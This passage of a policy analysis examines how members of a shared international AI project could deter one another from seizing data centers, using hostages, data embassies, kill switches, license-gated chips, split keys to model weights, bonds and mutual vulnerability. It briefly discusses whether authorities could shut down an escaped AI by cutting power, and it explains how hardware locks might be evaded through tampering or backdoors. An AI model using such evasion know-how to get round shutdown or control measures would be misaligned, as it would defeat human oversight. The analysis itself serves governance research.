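An outside attack can upset the balance between partners even when both have kept their word. In the earlier example, A and B each host 100 of the other's property. If a hostile neighbor destroys 70 of what B hosts, A has only 30 left on B's soil. A would still gain 80 by seizing B's centers but would lose only 60, so the attack gives it a reason to renege that it did not have before. A hostile state that understood this could attack a data center partly to break up the project. The members would need to agree beforehand on how and how soon A replaces a destroyed hostage, since rebuilding a data center takes far longer than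 seizing one.

The Straits Times reported in September that UAE officials would probably respond by spreading most of the campus over several sites, and that they were also considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading sites within one country gives some protection from missiles but none from the host government, whose police have authority at every site. Spreading them across several countries helps against both, unless the same enemy can reach them all. Brookings notes that no agreement with the host can guarantee that a data center is physically safe.

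### Data embassies

Some states have taken the opposite approach and asked their host to promise never to touch what they store there. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonia worried about losing its government records in an invasion, so it decided to keep copies of its essential data on servers in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. The two countries signed an agreement in June 2017 that makes the premises "inviolable", like those of an ordinary embassy (Euronews, 2019). According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, Estonia fully controls the servers, which can run the most critical public services as well as store backups. Monaco, which is too small to keep a backup at a safe distance within its own borders, signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

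Such agreements are still rare but may spread. The research firm Gartner forecasts that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have one by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*).

A data embassy reduces the expropriation hazard by forbidding the host to take anything, whatever the owner does. If Luxembourg kept this promise without exception, the servers would be useless as a hostage, because Estonia could break any agreement with Luxembourg and lose nothing. The promise is credible mainly because Luxembourg has little reason to break it. Another country's population register and land records are hardly any use to Luxembourg, so α is close to zero, and seizing them would damage its reputation as a safe place for other people's data and money.

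An AI data center would be a far more tempting target than an embassy, and legal immunity would protect it less. Even embassies have not always been safe. In 1979 militants supported by Iran's new leaders occupied the US embassy in Tehran and held its staff for 444 days, although international law protected both.

The treaty for a shared AI project might still borrow part of the idea by making each partner's data centers inviolable until a named body finds that their owner has broken the agreement. A host that seized a center on a pretext would then be violating an explicit rule in view of the other members. But a powerful member could delay or block the finding, as the United States could under Forethought's voting rules. The owner might erase everything on the machines before the host had permission to enter the building.

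## Switches and locks that make seized assets useless

If an owner can disable its machines remotely, they are worth less to a host that seizes them, which lowers α. Members of a shared AI project could do this with kill switches, chips that need regular permission to run, or model weights that no member can unlock alone.

In the earlier example, the data center was worth 100 to its owner, 150 to a host that also got a usable copy of the weights, and 80 to a host that did not. If the chips also stop working, the host is left with the building and its power supply, worth 30. A host that cannot buy replacement chips might value these at only 20, which would make α 0.2.

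### Kill switches

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare kill switches for AI to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. A switch could act on a single chip, on network connections or on a whole building. They point out that whoever controls the switch need not own the system. The partners want this because it would let Germany or Japan stop machines in the United States.

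Cutting the electricity is the crudest method. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI this way on their own territory, and concluded that the authorities could not count on it. Officials had no lawful way to cut the power quickly, and in two recent events backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A foreign partner would be in a worse position, since the host controls both the grid and the police who guard the generators.

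A switch inside the machines avoids that problem, but if it needs a command to shut them down, the host can cut the cables before its soldiers go in. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission, a design engineers call a deadman's switch.

### Chips that need permission to run

Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is turned on. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key and sends the signature back as a license. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such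 as routing data across the chip.

Because the random number is different each time, a host cannot reuse an old license. It also cannot extract the secret key, because the key is never on the chip. To bypass the licensing, it would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this on thousands of other chips. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

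He suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop honest users. After a seizure, the host could keep using the chips until the licenses ran out. A week of use is a trivial share of the chips' value, about 0.5% of a four-year working life, but a week of sole access to the most advanced AI might be worth a great deal. Shorter licenses would reduce this risk, but a brief network failure could shut down an honest host.

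### Splitting the key to the weights

Encryption makes the file of model weights unreadable to anyone without the key. The members can split this short key among themselves using secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two members who combine their points can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One member alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six members instead of two, they use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic, so that even five points reveal nothing about the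 secret.

Forethought's two-thirds rule would, if technically feasible, require six of the nine founders to agree to unlock the weights, so any four could block it. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, but any six of the other eight founders could do so without it.

This protects the eight better than the draft treaty does. Under the treaty, releasing the weights takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with its 52%, would have the votes to block a release, but six of its partners would have the technical means to release the weights anyway.

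If war or sabotage destroyed four founders' shares, nobody could unlock the weights again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys that sign chip licenses in several places, and the founders could protect their shares the same way. Each backup is another target for thieves, although a thief would need shares from six different founders.

Splitting the key protects only stored copies of the weights. A machine that runs the AI has to read the weights, and according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), data sits unencrypted in the memory of AI chips during computation. Once six founders have unlocked the weights for a data center, they cannot lock them again if the host seizes the machines.

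Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a host may have to break into only one device to get the weights. It could then run the AI on chips of its own that need no license. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so even a modest national data center might be enough. The weights are therefore most exposed in the data centers that run the AI for the project's daily work, and safest in one that is not running it.

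### Who may pull the switch

Forethought's plan leaves open whether the leader of one founding country may use the kill switches alone. American lawmakers who want kill switches for domestic AI have a similar problem. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. In a shared AI project, the rule for using the switch matters as much as the switch itself, because the rule determines which members can exploit the others.

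If any founder can trigger a shutdown alone, a host that seizes a center faces eight governments, each of which can shut it down. But every founder also gains a veto over the whole project. Suppose a day's shutdown costs the members 100 in total. A founder with a 2% stake loses 2 while the others lose 98, so a weak member could hold up stronger ones by demanding money or a trade concession for not using the switch. A disarmed partner might well like the rule for that reason, since it has few other ways to influence the others.

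The strongest member could abuse the rule as well. Just before reneging, it could switch off every center abroad, including those it had offered as hostages. Its partners could shut down the centers on its soil in return, but its private companies would probably still have plenty of chips outside the project, while its partners would have almost none.

If six founders must agree to pull the switch, no single founder can blackmail the project, but a small disarmed partner may be left unprotected. Suppose the United States cuts off New Zealand's access to the joint AI but treats the other seven founders well. New Zealand would have to persuade five of them to anger the United States by shutting down data centers they use themselves. They would probably just protest. If pulling the switch counted as enforcement under the draft treaty, the United States could also block it.

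Licenses change which side has to find allies. If a kill switch needs six founders, the victims must find six governments willing to act. Under a license that requires six founders to approve a chip's continued use, the offender must find five others willing to approve it. Undecided governments therefore help the offender under a kill switch and hurt it under a license. With a license, New Zealand would need only three other founders to refuse along with it to stop the chips.

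| Approvals a chip needs, out of nine | Founders that must refuse to stop it | What happens if one founder seizes a center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | The host approves the chips itself |
| 6 | 4 | The chips stop unless five others approve |
| 9 | 1 | The chips stop if any other founder refuses |

Aarne and Petrie discuss arrangements close to both extremes. In one, each bloc of states can disable much of the others' computing power. They do not expect states to use this veto regularly, but think it would give states that are behind some leverage over those that are ahead. In the other, a chip can run with a license from any one of several major states, so it stops only if all of them refuse. They suggest this as a protection against abuse of power, and it would serve that purpose well, but it would be useless against a seizure by one of those states.

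The members could also combine the rules, for example by letting any founder pause a data center for two days but requiring six founders to extend the pause. A founder that paused one without good reason might lose the right for a year. A victim could then react without waiting for a vote, while a blackmailer could threaten only two days of losses.

### Useless and usable hostages

In the earlier example of unequal siting, A hosts B's property worth 150, B hosts A's property worth 40, and cooperation is worth 30 to each. With an α of 0.8, A gains 120 by seizing B's centers and loses 70. If locks reduce α to 0.2, A gains only 30 and still loses 70, so it does better by keeping its word, even though the data centers stay where they are. Any α below about 0.47 would also make seizure a net loss for A.

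Locks also help if A doubts that B would dare to retaliate. If A were sure that B would do nothing, A would expect to lose only the 30 from cooperation after a seizure. It would gain 90 overall with an α of 0.8, but would break even with an α of 0.2.

Locking only the weights would achieve much less. The host would still have working chips and engineers who had learned a great deal from the joint project, so it could train a new model. This would take time, and it might be worse than the joint AI, but α would still be about 0.8. The partners need to lock the chips as well to bring α down to 0.2.

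Locks reduce what B can recover if A seizes assets anyway, perhaps because A wants sole control of the AI and does not care about the property. B then takes over the centers it hosts, which are worth 40 to A, and recovers 8 instead of the 32 it would recover without locks.

On these figures alone, B should accept the locks. A seizure costs B 180, made up of the 150 of property and the 30 it would have gained from cooperation. Its net loss is 148 without locks and 172 with them. If the chance of a seizure is 20% without locks, they are worth having if they reduce it to about 17% or less. They would probably reduce it much further, since they remove most of A's gain.

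For a disarmed partner, however, the difference between 32 and 8 may matter more than it appears to. With a data center full of working chips, the country could start a new national AI program. If it had only the building and a good power supply, it would first have to find chips elsewhere, just when everyone else was looking for them too. The locks also give B less reason to retaliate. Without them, B gains from taking over A's centers unless it expects A to do more than 32 in further damage. The locks lower that threshold to 8.

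In a project with many members, the locks could work differently for the offender and its victims. Suppose every chip needs approval from six of nine founders and one founder seizes a center. The other eight can refuse to license the offender's chips while licensing the chips they take over in return. They can also unlock a stored copy of the weights without the offender's share. α would be about 0.2 for the offender and still about 0.8 for the victims. B would get its 32 back, and A would be no better off for having seized the centers.

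This would remove most of the trade-off, but only if no single member holds the keys and at least six of the eight agree on who broke the agreement and are willing to help the victim. A small country cannot take that help for granted. In a project with only two partners, requiring both to approve a license stops everyone's chips after a breach, while requiring only one approval lets both partners keep using theirs.

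### Trust in the hardware

These locks fail if a member has built a way around them. A state with a good laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers doing this to thousands of chips one by one economically implausible. He is more worried that a state could hide a back door in the design or at the factory, because every chip in a production run would then contain it. The United States would be an obvious suspect, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. It could use a back door to run its own chips without a license, or to stop its partners' chips whatever the quorum decided.

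Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of states could each make a security processor for every device, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither group would then have to trust the other's work. Aarne and Petrie also suggest having inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If the inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand tampered devices.

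Such sampling is decent protection against a host that wants to unlock a whole data center. But a host that wants to copy the weights may need only one tampered device, which the inspectors would find one time in a thousand.

### How far the hardware has come

Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they were to use in April 2026. He placed off-switches in chips and remote disablement among the methods that still need research, which are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He ranked cryptographic control by several parties lower, as speculative. Nobody had built a prototype of it or settled basic questions such as what happens when one party does not respond.

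This may be slightly too pessimistic about prototypes. The forum post *can hardware save us from software* mentions a successful November 2024 demonstration of an early flexHEG, a device that puts a separate security processor in charge of an AI chip. But it adds that flexHEGs are not ready for deployment.

Ansari cites an estimate that the least mature mechanisms, including enforcement built into chips, would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. A shared AI project could shorten the second period because it needs locks only on the chips it buys. A version in firmware, a chip's built-in software, could also come sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that receive a fixed budget of computation and have to check in for more, and notes that hardware enforcement would be more robust but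 take longer to build.

Protection for the weights is closer to being ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that it is achievable on existing hardware, without special chips. That may be true against hackers, but a host has physical access to the machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubted that existing chips were secure enough against well-funded states.

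Companies and legislators have so far paid more attention to tracking chips than to disabling them. In late November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require ways to verify the location of advanced chips. An industry group called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but one of its sponsors said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Tracking would help the partners notice if a host moved chips out of a joint data center, but it would not stop the host from using them.

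The political obstacles may last longer than the technical ones. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it gives whoever controls it so much power over them. He is writing about countries that import American chips, but in a shared AI project the United States would also have to let foreign partners control a switch that could stop data centers on American soil. It might agree before the joint AI is very powerful, when the switch seems unlikely to matter.

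A project that started before the hardware was ready would have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, and each member could station its own staff in every joint data center. The staff could raise the alarm and perhaps destroy the keys on the machines before soldiers reached them, but they could not disable any chips after the host had removed them from the building.

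## Money posted as a bond

A data center is an awkward hostage because its chips age and its owner can lock it. Money has neither problem and is worth the same to both sides, so Williamson remarked that it would seem to be the ideal hostage. But he also saw three weaknesses in it, and each could cause a dispute in a shared AI project.

### Three weaknesses

A partner that collects the bond when a promise is broken profits from the breach and may therefore cause it. Suppose the United States posts $10 billion and promises its partners to open a joint data center in Texas by a fixed date. The electrical transformers come from South Korea, which would receive part of the forfeited money. South Korea could legally withhold the export permits until the date had passed. Williamson cites legal scholars who pointed out that courts refuse to enforce agreed damages when one party deliberately induced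 the breach. States would have to write that exception into their treaty and find someone to apply it.

In ordinary trade, posting a bond can be worthwhile even if the holder is fairly dishonest. In the running example, the buyer gained 0.125 without a hostage and 0.17 with one worth 0.15. If the price stays the same, the buyer is still better off posting the 0.15 as long as the seller wrongly keeps it after less than about 39% of completed purchases. But a buyer that expects to lose its deposit sometimes will demand better terms and cancel more often.

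A second difficulty is deciding how large the bond should be. Williamson's seller may claim to have invested the full amount when it has invested much less, and then contrive a breach to collect a bond set to match the claim. A disarmed partner could do the same. It might announce that it had closed a $20 billion national AI program while moving the best researchers to a secret military laboratory, so that it gave up only $5 billion. Williamson thought the problem minor where many reputable sellers compete, but countries that give up AI programs are not in a competitive market, and much of the evidence of what they gave up would be classified.

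Honest partners can still disagree about cases the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose it gives every member equal access to the project's "models", and the project then produces a system that designs chips far better than people can. The United States offers its partners the finished designs but not the system, arguing that a design tool is not a model under the treaty. The partners threaten to claim the bond. Each side can now use the bond to bargain over a question nobody considered when they signed.

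*Money transfers versus hostages as guarantors of contractual performance* shows that a hostage worthless to its holder, like the eldest son whom Friedman offers as a guest, has no advantage over money unless courts or the holder's reputation support it. One likely reason is that a holder with no use for the son can still ransom him for close to what he is worth to his father. The partners in an AI project therefore cannot avoid the first weakness by replacing money with something else. They need someone with no stake in the outcome to decide when the giver has broken its word.

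### Designing a bond

A partner that holds the money can keep it, so a neutral holder is safer. One candidate is the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own and whose charter protects deposits from seizure in peace and war. A neutral holder gains nothing from a false claim, but it has to withstand pressure from both sides and may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about enforcing the treaty.

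Who judges a breach matters at least as much as who holds the money. If the members judge breaches under the voting rules in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States can block any finding against itself. Arbitrators whom the members appoint before any dispute arises would be harder to block, particularly if the holder has to pay as soon as it receives their ruling.

The members also have to decide who gets the forfeited money. Suppose eight partners would split a bond of $8 billion equally. Each would gain $1 billion if the arbitrators found the party that posted it guilty, which gives them all a financial motive to look for violations. Giving the money to a cause outside the project, such as vaccination campaigns, would remove that motive, but a disarmed partner would then receive nothing for its loss. The treaty could instead fix each disarmed partner's compensation at the signing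 and require the rest to be given away. The compensation could be based on what the partner declares its closed program was worth, with a yearly premium in proportion to that figure to discourage exaggeration.

Finally, a member must not be able to cancel the money it posts. If the United States deposited its own Treasury bonds, it could break its commitment to the project and then refuse to pay the bonds. It would have to post gold or its partners' currencies instead. Other members would be unwise to post dollars in an American bank, where Washington could freeze them.

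### The Algiers Security Account

The United States and Iran used a bond of this kind while they were hostile to each other. In January 1981 Iran released the staff of the American embassy in Tehran under the Algiers Accords, which Algeria had mediated. The United States agreed to return Iranian assets it had frozen and to lift the court orders that American companies had obtained against Iranian property. In place of those orders, the companies could bring their claims before a new tribunal in The Hague, and a bond would pay any awards they won.

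Under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, half of the money coming from American banks went to Iran and half into a Security Account, until the account held $1 billion. Iran had to top up the account promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. Iran would then get back whatever remained.

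A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the money, and the Central Bank of Algeria acted as escrow agent. The United States had no access to the account, so it could gain nothing by contriving a breach. The account was also easy to fund, because Iran did not have to send any money. The first $1 billion came from about $2 billion of Iranian assets that the United States transferred to the Dutch bank in August 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

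Iran topped up the account for many years. On November 5, 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to about $254 million, and Iran did not restore it. The United States complained in January 1993 and filed a claim that September. Iran answered that the account existed only to pay awards, that it had paid them all, and that the two private claims still pending came to at most $62 million before interest. It called the arrangement exceptional and one-sided, since the United States had posted nothing to secure awards in Iran's favor. The two governments also disagreed over the phrase "any amount remaining", which Iran read as permission to keep less than $500 million in the account.

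The tribunal took more than seven years to decide. In December 2000 it ruled that Iran had been violating its duty since late 1992, but it declined to order payment because it expected Iran to comply. Iran did not comply, and in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges "requested" that Iran replenish the account and added that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They also refused to make Iran pay before its own claims against the United States could continue.

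The money already in the account worked as a bond. By the time of the second case, Iran had paid every award to a private American claimant, more than $2 billion in all. But it did not meet its duty to add more money, since this was an ordinary promise with no hostage behind it. Iran fairly pointed out that the balance was about four times the value of the remaining private claims, so its refusal did little harm. However, the United States had a large counterclaim pending and lost some of its security for that claim.

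A shared AI project would depend more on topping up, because a disarmed partner gives up more as the joint AI advances. It would be safer to collect the largest sum at the start and return parts of it as the giver meets its obligations. Alternatively, the project could withhold money it owes the giver, such as a share of its revenue. In the first case, the United States asked for a similar power to pay its own debts to Iran into the account until the balance was back at $500 million. The tribunal refused, so a project's members would need to write this power into their treaty.

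### Deposits under the EU's fiscal rules

The European Union tried deposits among friendly states that shared a working court. Under rules from 1997, a country using the euro that ran a deficit above 3% of its economic output, and ignored instructions to reduce it, had to make an interest-free deposit. The amount was 0.2% of output plus a tenth of the excess over 3%, up to 0.5% a year. A country with a deficit of 5% would have deposited 0.4%. If the country still did nothing for two years, the deposit would normally become a fine.

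No country has ever made such a deposit. In November 2003 the European Commission, which proposes penalties, wanted to move the procedure against France and Germany a step closer to penalties, but the national finance ministers, who had the final decision, suspended it. In 2011, after the debt crisis began, the EU changed the voting rule for euro countries so that a proposed penalty takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it. Spain and Portugal later missed their targets, but in 2016 the Commission proposed fines of zero, which the ministers accepted. A 2024 reform reduced the fines to up to 0.05% of output every six months.

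Two features of the deposit explain much of this. A country had to pay it only after breaking the rules, when it was already short of money, whereas a true bond is paid to the holder in advance. And the ministers who judged a country knew that their own country might be judged next. In a shared AI project with nine founders, most would have a late payment or an awkward secret themselves, and might be equally lenient.

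The EU has collected money for smaller offenses. It fined Spain €19 million in 2015 and Austria €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities in each country had misreported financial data. These were fines rather than deposits. The sums were small, the facts were fairly clear, and neither government had to abandon an important policy to avoid the fine.

### Deposits in the laboratory

Economists have studied deposits as a way to enforce climate agreements, where each country can gain by leaving the emissions cuts to the others. Laboratory experiments on these deposits use a public goods game. Suppose five players have ten tokens each, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each of the five. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 20 instead of 10. But a player who keeps the ten tokens gives up only the 4 that they would have paid back to that player, and so gains 6 by cheating.

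In 2009, Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a remedy in which every player pays a deposit before the game and gets it back by contributing. With a deposit of 7, a cheater gains 6 but loses 7, so contributing becomes the better choice. If one player refuses to pay, the others get their money back and the group plays without the scheme, so nobody is bound while another player is free. This rule would be valuable to states considering whether to close their AI programs.

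Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested deposits of this kind in experiments modeled on environmental agreements and found that the deposits raised cooperation considerably. Encouragingly, participants accepted the scheme voluntarily and responded to it as the theory predicts. But the experimenters held the deposits, saw every contribution and always gave refunds when due, so none of Williamson's three weaknesses could arise.

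Members could keep the bond smaller by contributing in steps. If a state delivers its chips in twelve monthly shipments, and its partners stop theirs as soon as it misses one, it can gain at most about a month's worth by cheating, so a bond of that size is enough. This works for chips and money, but not for the weights of a finished model, which a thief can take all at once.

### Russia's reserves

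The freezing of Russia's central bank reserves gives some idea of how holders treat foreign money, although Russia never posted the reserves as a bond. In February 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments blocked roughly $300 billion of them. The largest part was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities and cash for other financial institutions. Euroclear had €204 billion of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026 (Мамаев, 2026, *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*).

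The reserves did not deter the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a month later that nobody had predicted the freeze. If that was true, the Russian government had seen almost no chance of losing the money, and under the deterrence condition even an enormous hostage then has no effect. The advantage of a bond is that its giver knows in advance what it can lose and why.

So far the EU has taken the interest but not the principal. The assets earned €2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Euroclear set aside €1.5 billion of that for the EU, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). It had already paid the EU about €6.6 billion and expected to pay another €1.4 billion in July.

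In late 2025 EU leaders debated using the principal of the frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine. The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed this, and the leaders eventually agreed to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets instead (Belga, *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*). Belgium feared that it would bear disproportionate costs and that other members would not share the risk (The Brussels Times, *EU*, 2026).

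Events in 2026 gave the holder more reason to be careful. In May a Moscow court ruled for the Russian central bank in its claim against Euroclear, and in July it rejected the company's appeal, although Euroclear does not recognize the court's authority. In September the bank challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that handing over about €185 billion could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

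In October the United States proposed that Europe release some of the frozen Russian assets into an arrangement managed by Washington (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Washington wants Europe to unblock frozen Russian assets*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). In November the European Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into the talks on the next long-term budget would make those talks impossible (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). Slovakia, Czechia, Hungary and Bulgaria do not intend to take part even in the loan (The Irish Times, *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan*, 2026), which Ukraine would repay only after Russia pays compensation (EconoTimes, *EU's Proposed €45 Billion Loan Would Tie Ukraine Repayment to Russian Reparations*, 2026). In early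 December the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged that there was no progress on confiscation (Фенин, *Вести счеты*, 2026).

The EU has kept the reserves out of Russia's reach for nearly five years but has not spent the principal. A state that expects its bond to be frozen rather than taken has much less to fear. If the holder returns the principal after five years without interest, and money normally earns 3% a year, the state loses only about 14% of the bond's value. A $100 billion bond then deters about as well as a $14 billion bond that the holder would certainly take.

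A treaty that sets up a bond could avoid part of this trouble, because the giver would agree in advance on what counts as a breach and who receives the money. The EU had no such agreement with Russia. The members should also promise to cover the holder's losses if the giver retaliates, since otherwise the holder will hesitate, as Belgium did.

### How large a bond would have to be

A bond of $10 billion would be twenty times the minimum balance of the Algiers account, but only a third of the cost of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. At the beginning of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, mostly on data centers and chips, so $10 billion would cover about six days of their planned spending.

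Rich states could afford much more. An honest member gets its bond back, and if the holder invests the money safely in the meantime, the member loses little besides the use of it, though it could lose the bond by mistake. The strongest member could therefore conceivably post $100 billion or $200 billion, although its legislature might struggle to explain to voters why so much public money is held abroad.

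Even this looks small compared with what a state might hope to gain. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If sole control of the joint AI raised that by 1% for ten years, the gain would be $3 trillion. A $100 billion bond would have to be thirty times as large to offset it. If the state thought it had a 90% chance of copying the weights undetected, the bond would have to reach $30 trillion, more than twice the foreign reserves of all the world's central banks.

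If a state expects a decisive lead, no sum it could post would be likely to deter it. It might expect to become so rich that the loss would hardly matter, or so powerful that it could make the holder give the money back. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, because the members set the bond at the beginning.

Most governments would be less certain than that. Officials might doubt that the joint AI would work without their partners' chips and engineers, or that a lead would last. If geographic balance and hardware locks had already removed most of the expected gain, a $100 billion bond could outweigh what was left. Opponents of the plan inside the government could also point to the bond as a definite loss to weigh against a speculative benefit.

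### Late payments and refused inspections

Bonds are much better suited to small breaches. A member that pays its contribution three months late or turns inspectors away gains little, and its partners are almost certain to notice the same day, so the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. If keeping inspectors out saves a member $20 million in lost working time, a charge of $100 million is more than enough. The charge also helps against the gravest breaches, because it deters members from blocking the regular inspections that make it harder to copy the weights in secret.

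However, people can come to treat a fixed charge as the price of breaking a rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centers in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because they saw the fine as payment for the extra time, and the number stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Similarly, a government with a stolen copy of the weights in its data center would willingly pay $100 million to keep inspectors out.

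The members could double the charge after each refusal. Ten refusals would then cost about $102 billion, and the first two or three would give the other members time to prepare for something worse. The members could also suspend the licenses for the chips in that data center after a refusal until the inspectors had been inside. If a contribution was late, the holder could transfer the missing amount from the bond to the project on the due date and give the member thirty days to refill the bond. Iran's example suggests that a member that fails to refill it should lose its share of the computing time.

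## Mutual vulnerability when some partners have disarmed

A state can hold its partners to a bargain without holding their property if it can hurt them badly and they cannot prevent it. When all the parties can do this to each other, they live in mutual vulnerability, as the nuclear powers have since the 1960s. But the nuclear powers kept their weapons, while a disarmed partner in a shared AI project has given up the capability that the others would fear most.

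### Schelling's exchange of hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear standoff as an exchange of hostages. Rulers once sent relatives to live at each other's courts as a guarantee of peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had in effect done the same with their entire populations, who could remain at home because missiles could reach them there. Schelling thought that exchanging hostages might be the only way for enemies to make a bargain when they could not sue each other for breach.

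For a city, h is enormous and α is about zero, so neither government was tempted to destroy the other's cities without cause. But neither would have gained anything from revenge, which was also King Stephen's difficulty with the young William Marshal. Schelling's answer was that a threat can work even if nobody would calmly choose to carry it out. In a crisis, false alarms, frightened officers and standing orders create some chance of a war that neither side wants, and a government can deter its opponent by letting that chance grow.

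Mutual vulnerability reverses the usual ideas about defense. Missiles that can only hit cities don't endanger a country that keeps the peace, but a country that shields its own cities removes them as hostages and can attack more safely.

Schelling also considered universal disarmament in a 1962 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He pointed out that countries that scrap their weapons still know how to build them. In a crisis they would race to rearm, and peace would depend on whether the first to finish could stop the rest. Two equally disarmed countries might be fairly safe under those conditions, but a country that has closed its AI program while an ally hosts and runs the joint AI would start such a race years behind.

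### The ABM Treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. When the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit them in June 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defense was moral and attack was not. His government later changed its position, and on May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, which it shut down in 1976. Each side had thousands of warheads, so 100 interceptors could not protect a population.

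A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why both governments wanted to stay exposed. A nuclear first strike pays only if winning is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of striking. Suppose, with invented figures, that D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, winning must be worth more than 910. At 90%, anything above about 12 is enough. A shield over the attacker's cities works like a higher π, since it can stop the few missiles that survive the strike.

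The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Either could leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia could still retaliate after that, because it had far more missiles than the planned American defenses could stop. The arsenals created the mutual vulnerability, and the treaty had made it harder to escape. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for armed states that want to preserve a balance, but a poor one for a state that has nothing to retaliate with.

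### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known AI version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this should deter it from trying. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open attacks on data centers.

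Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt because they need data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and depend on supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, much the same idea as limiting missile defenses.

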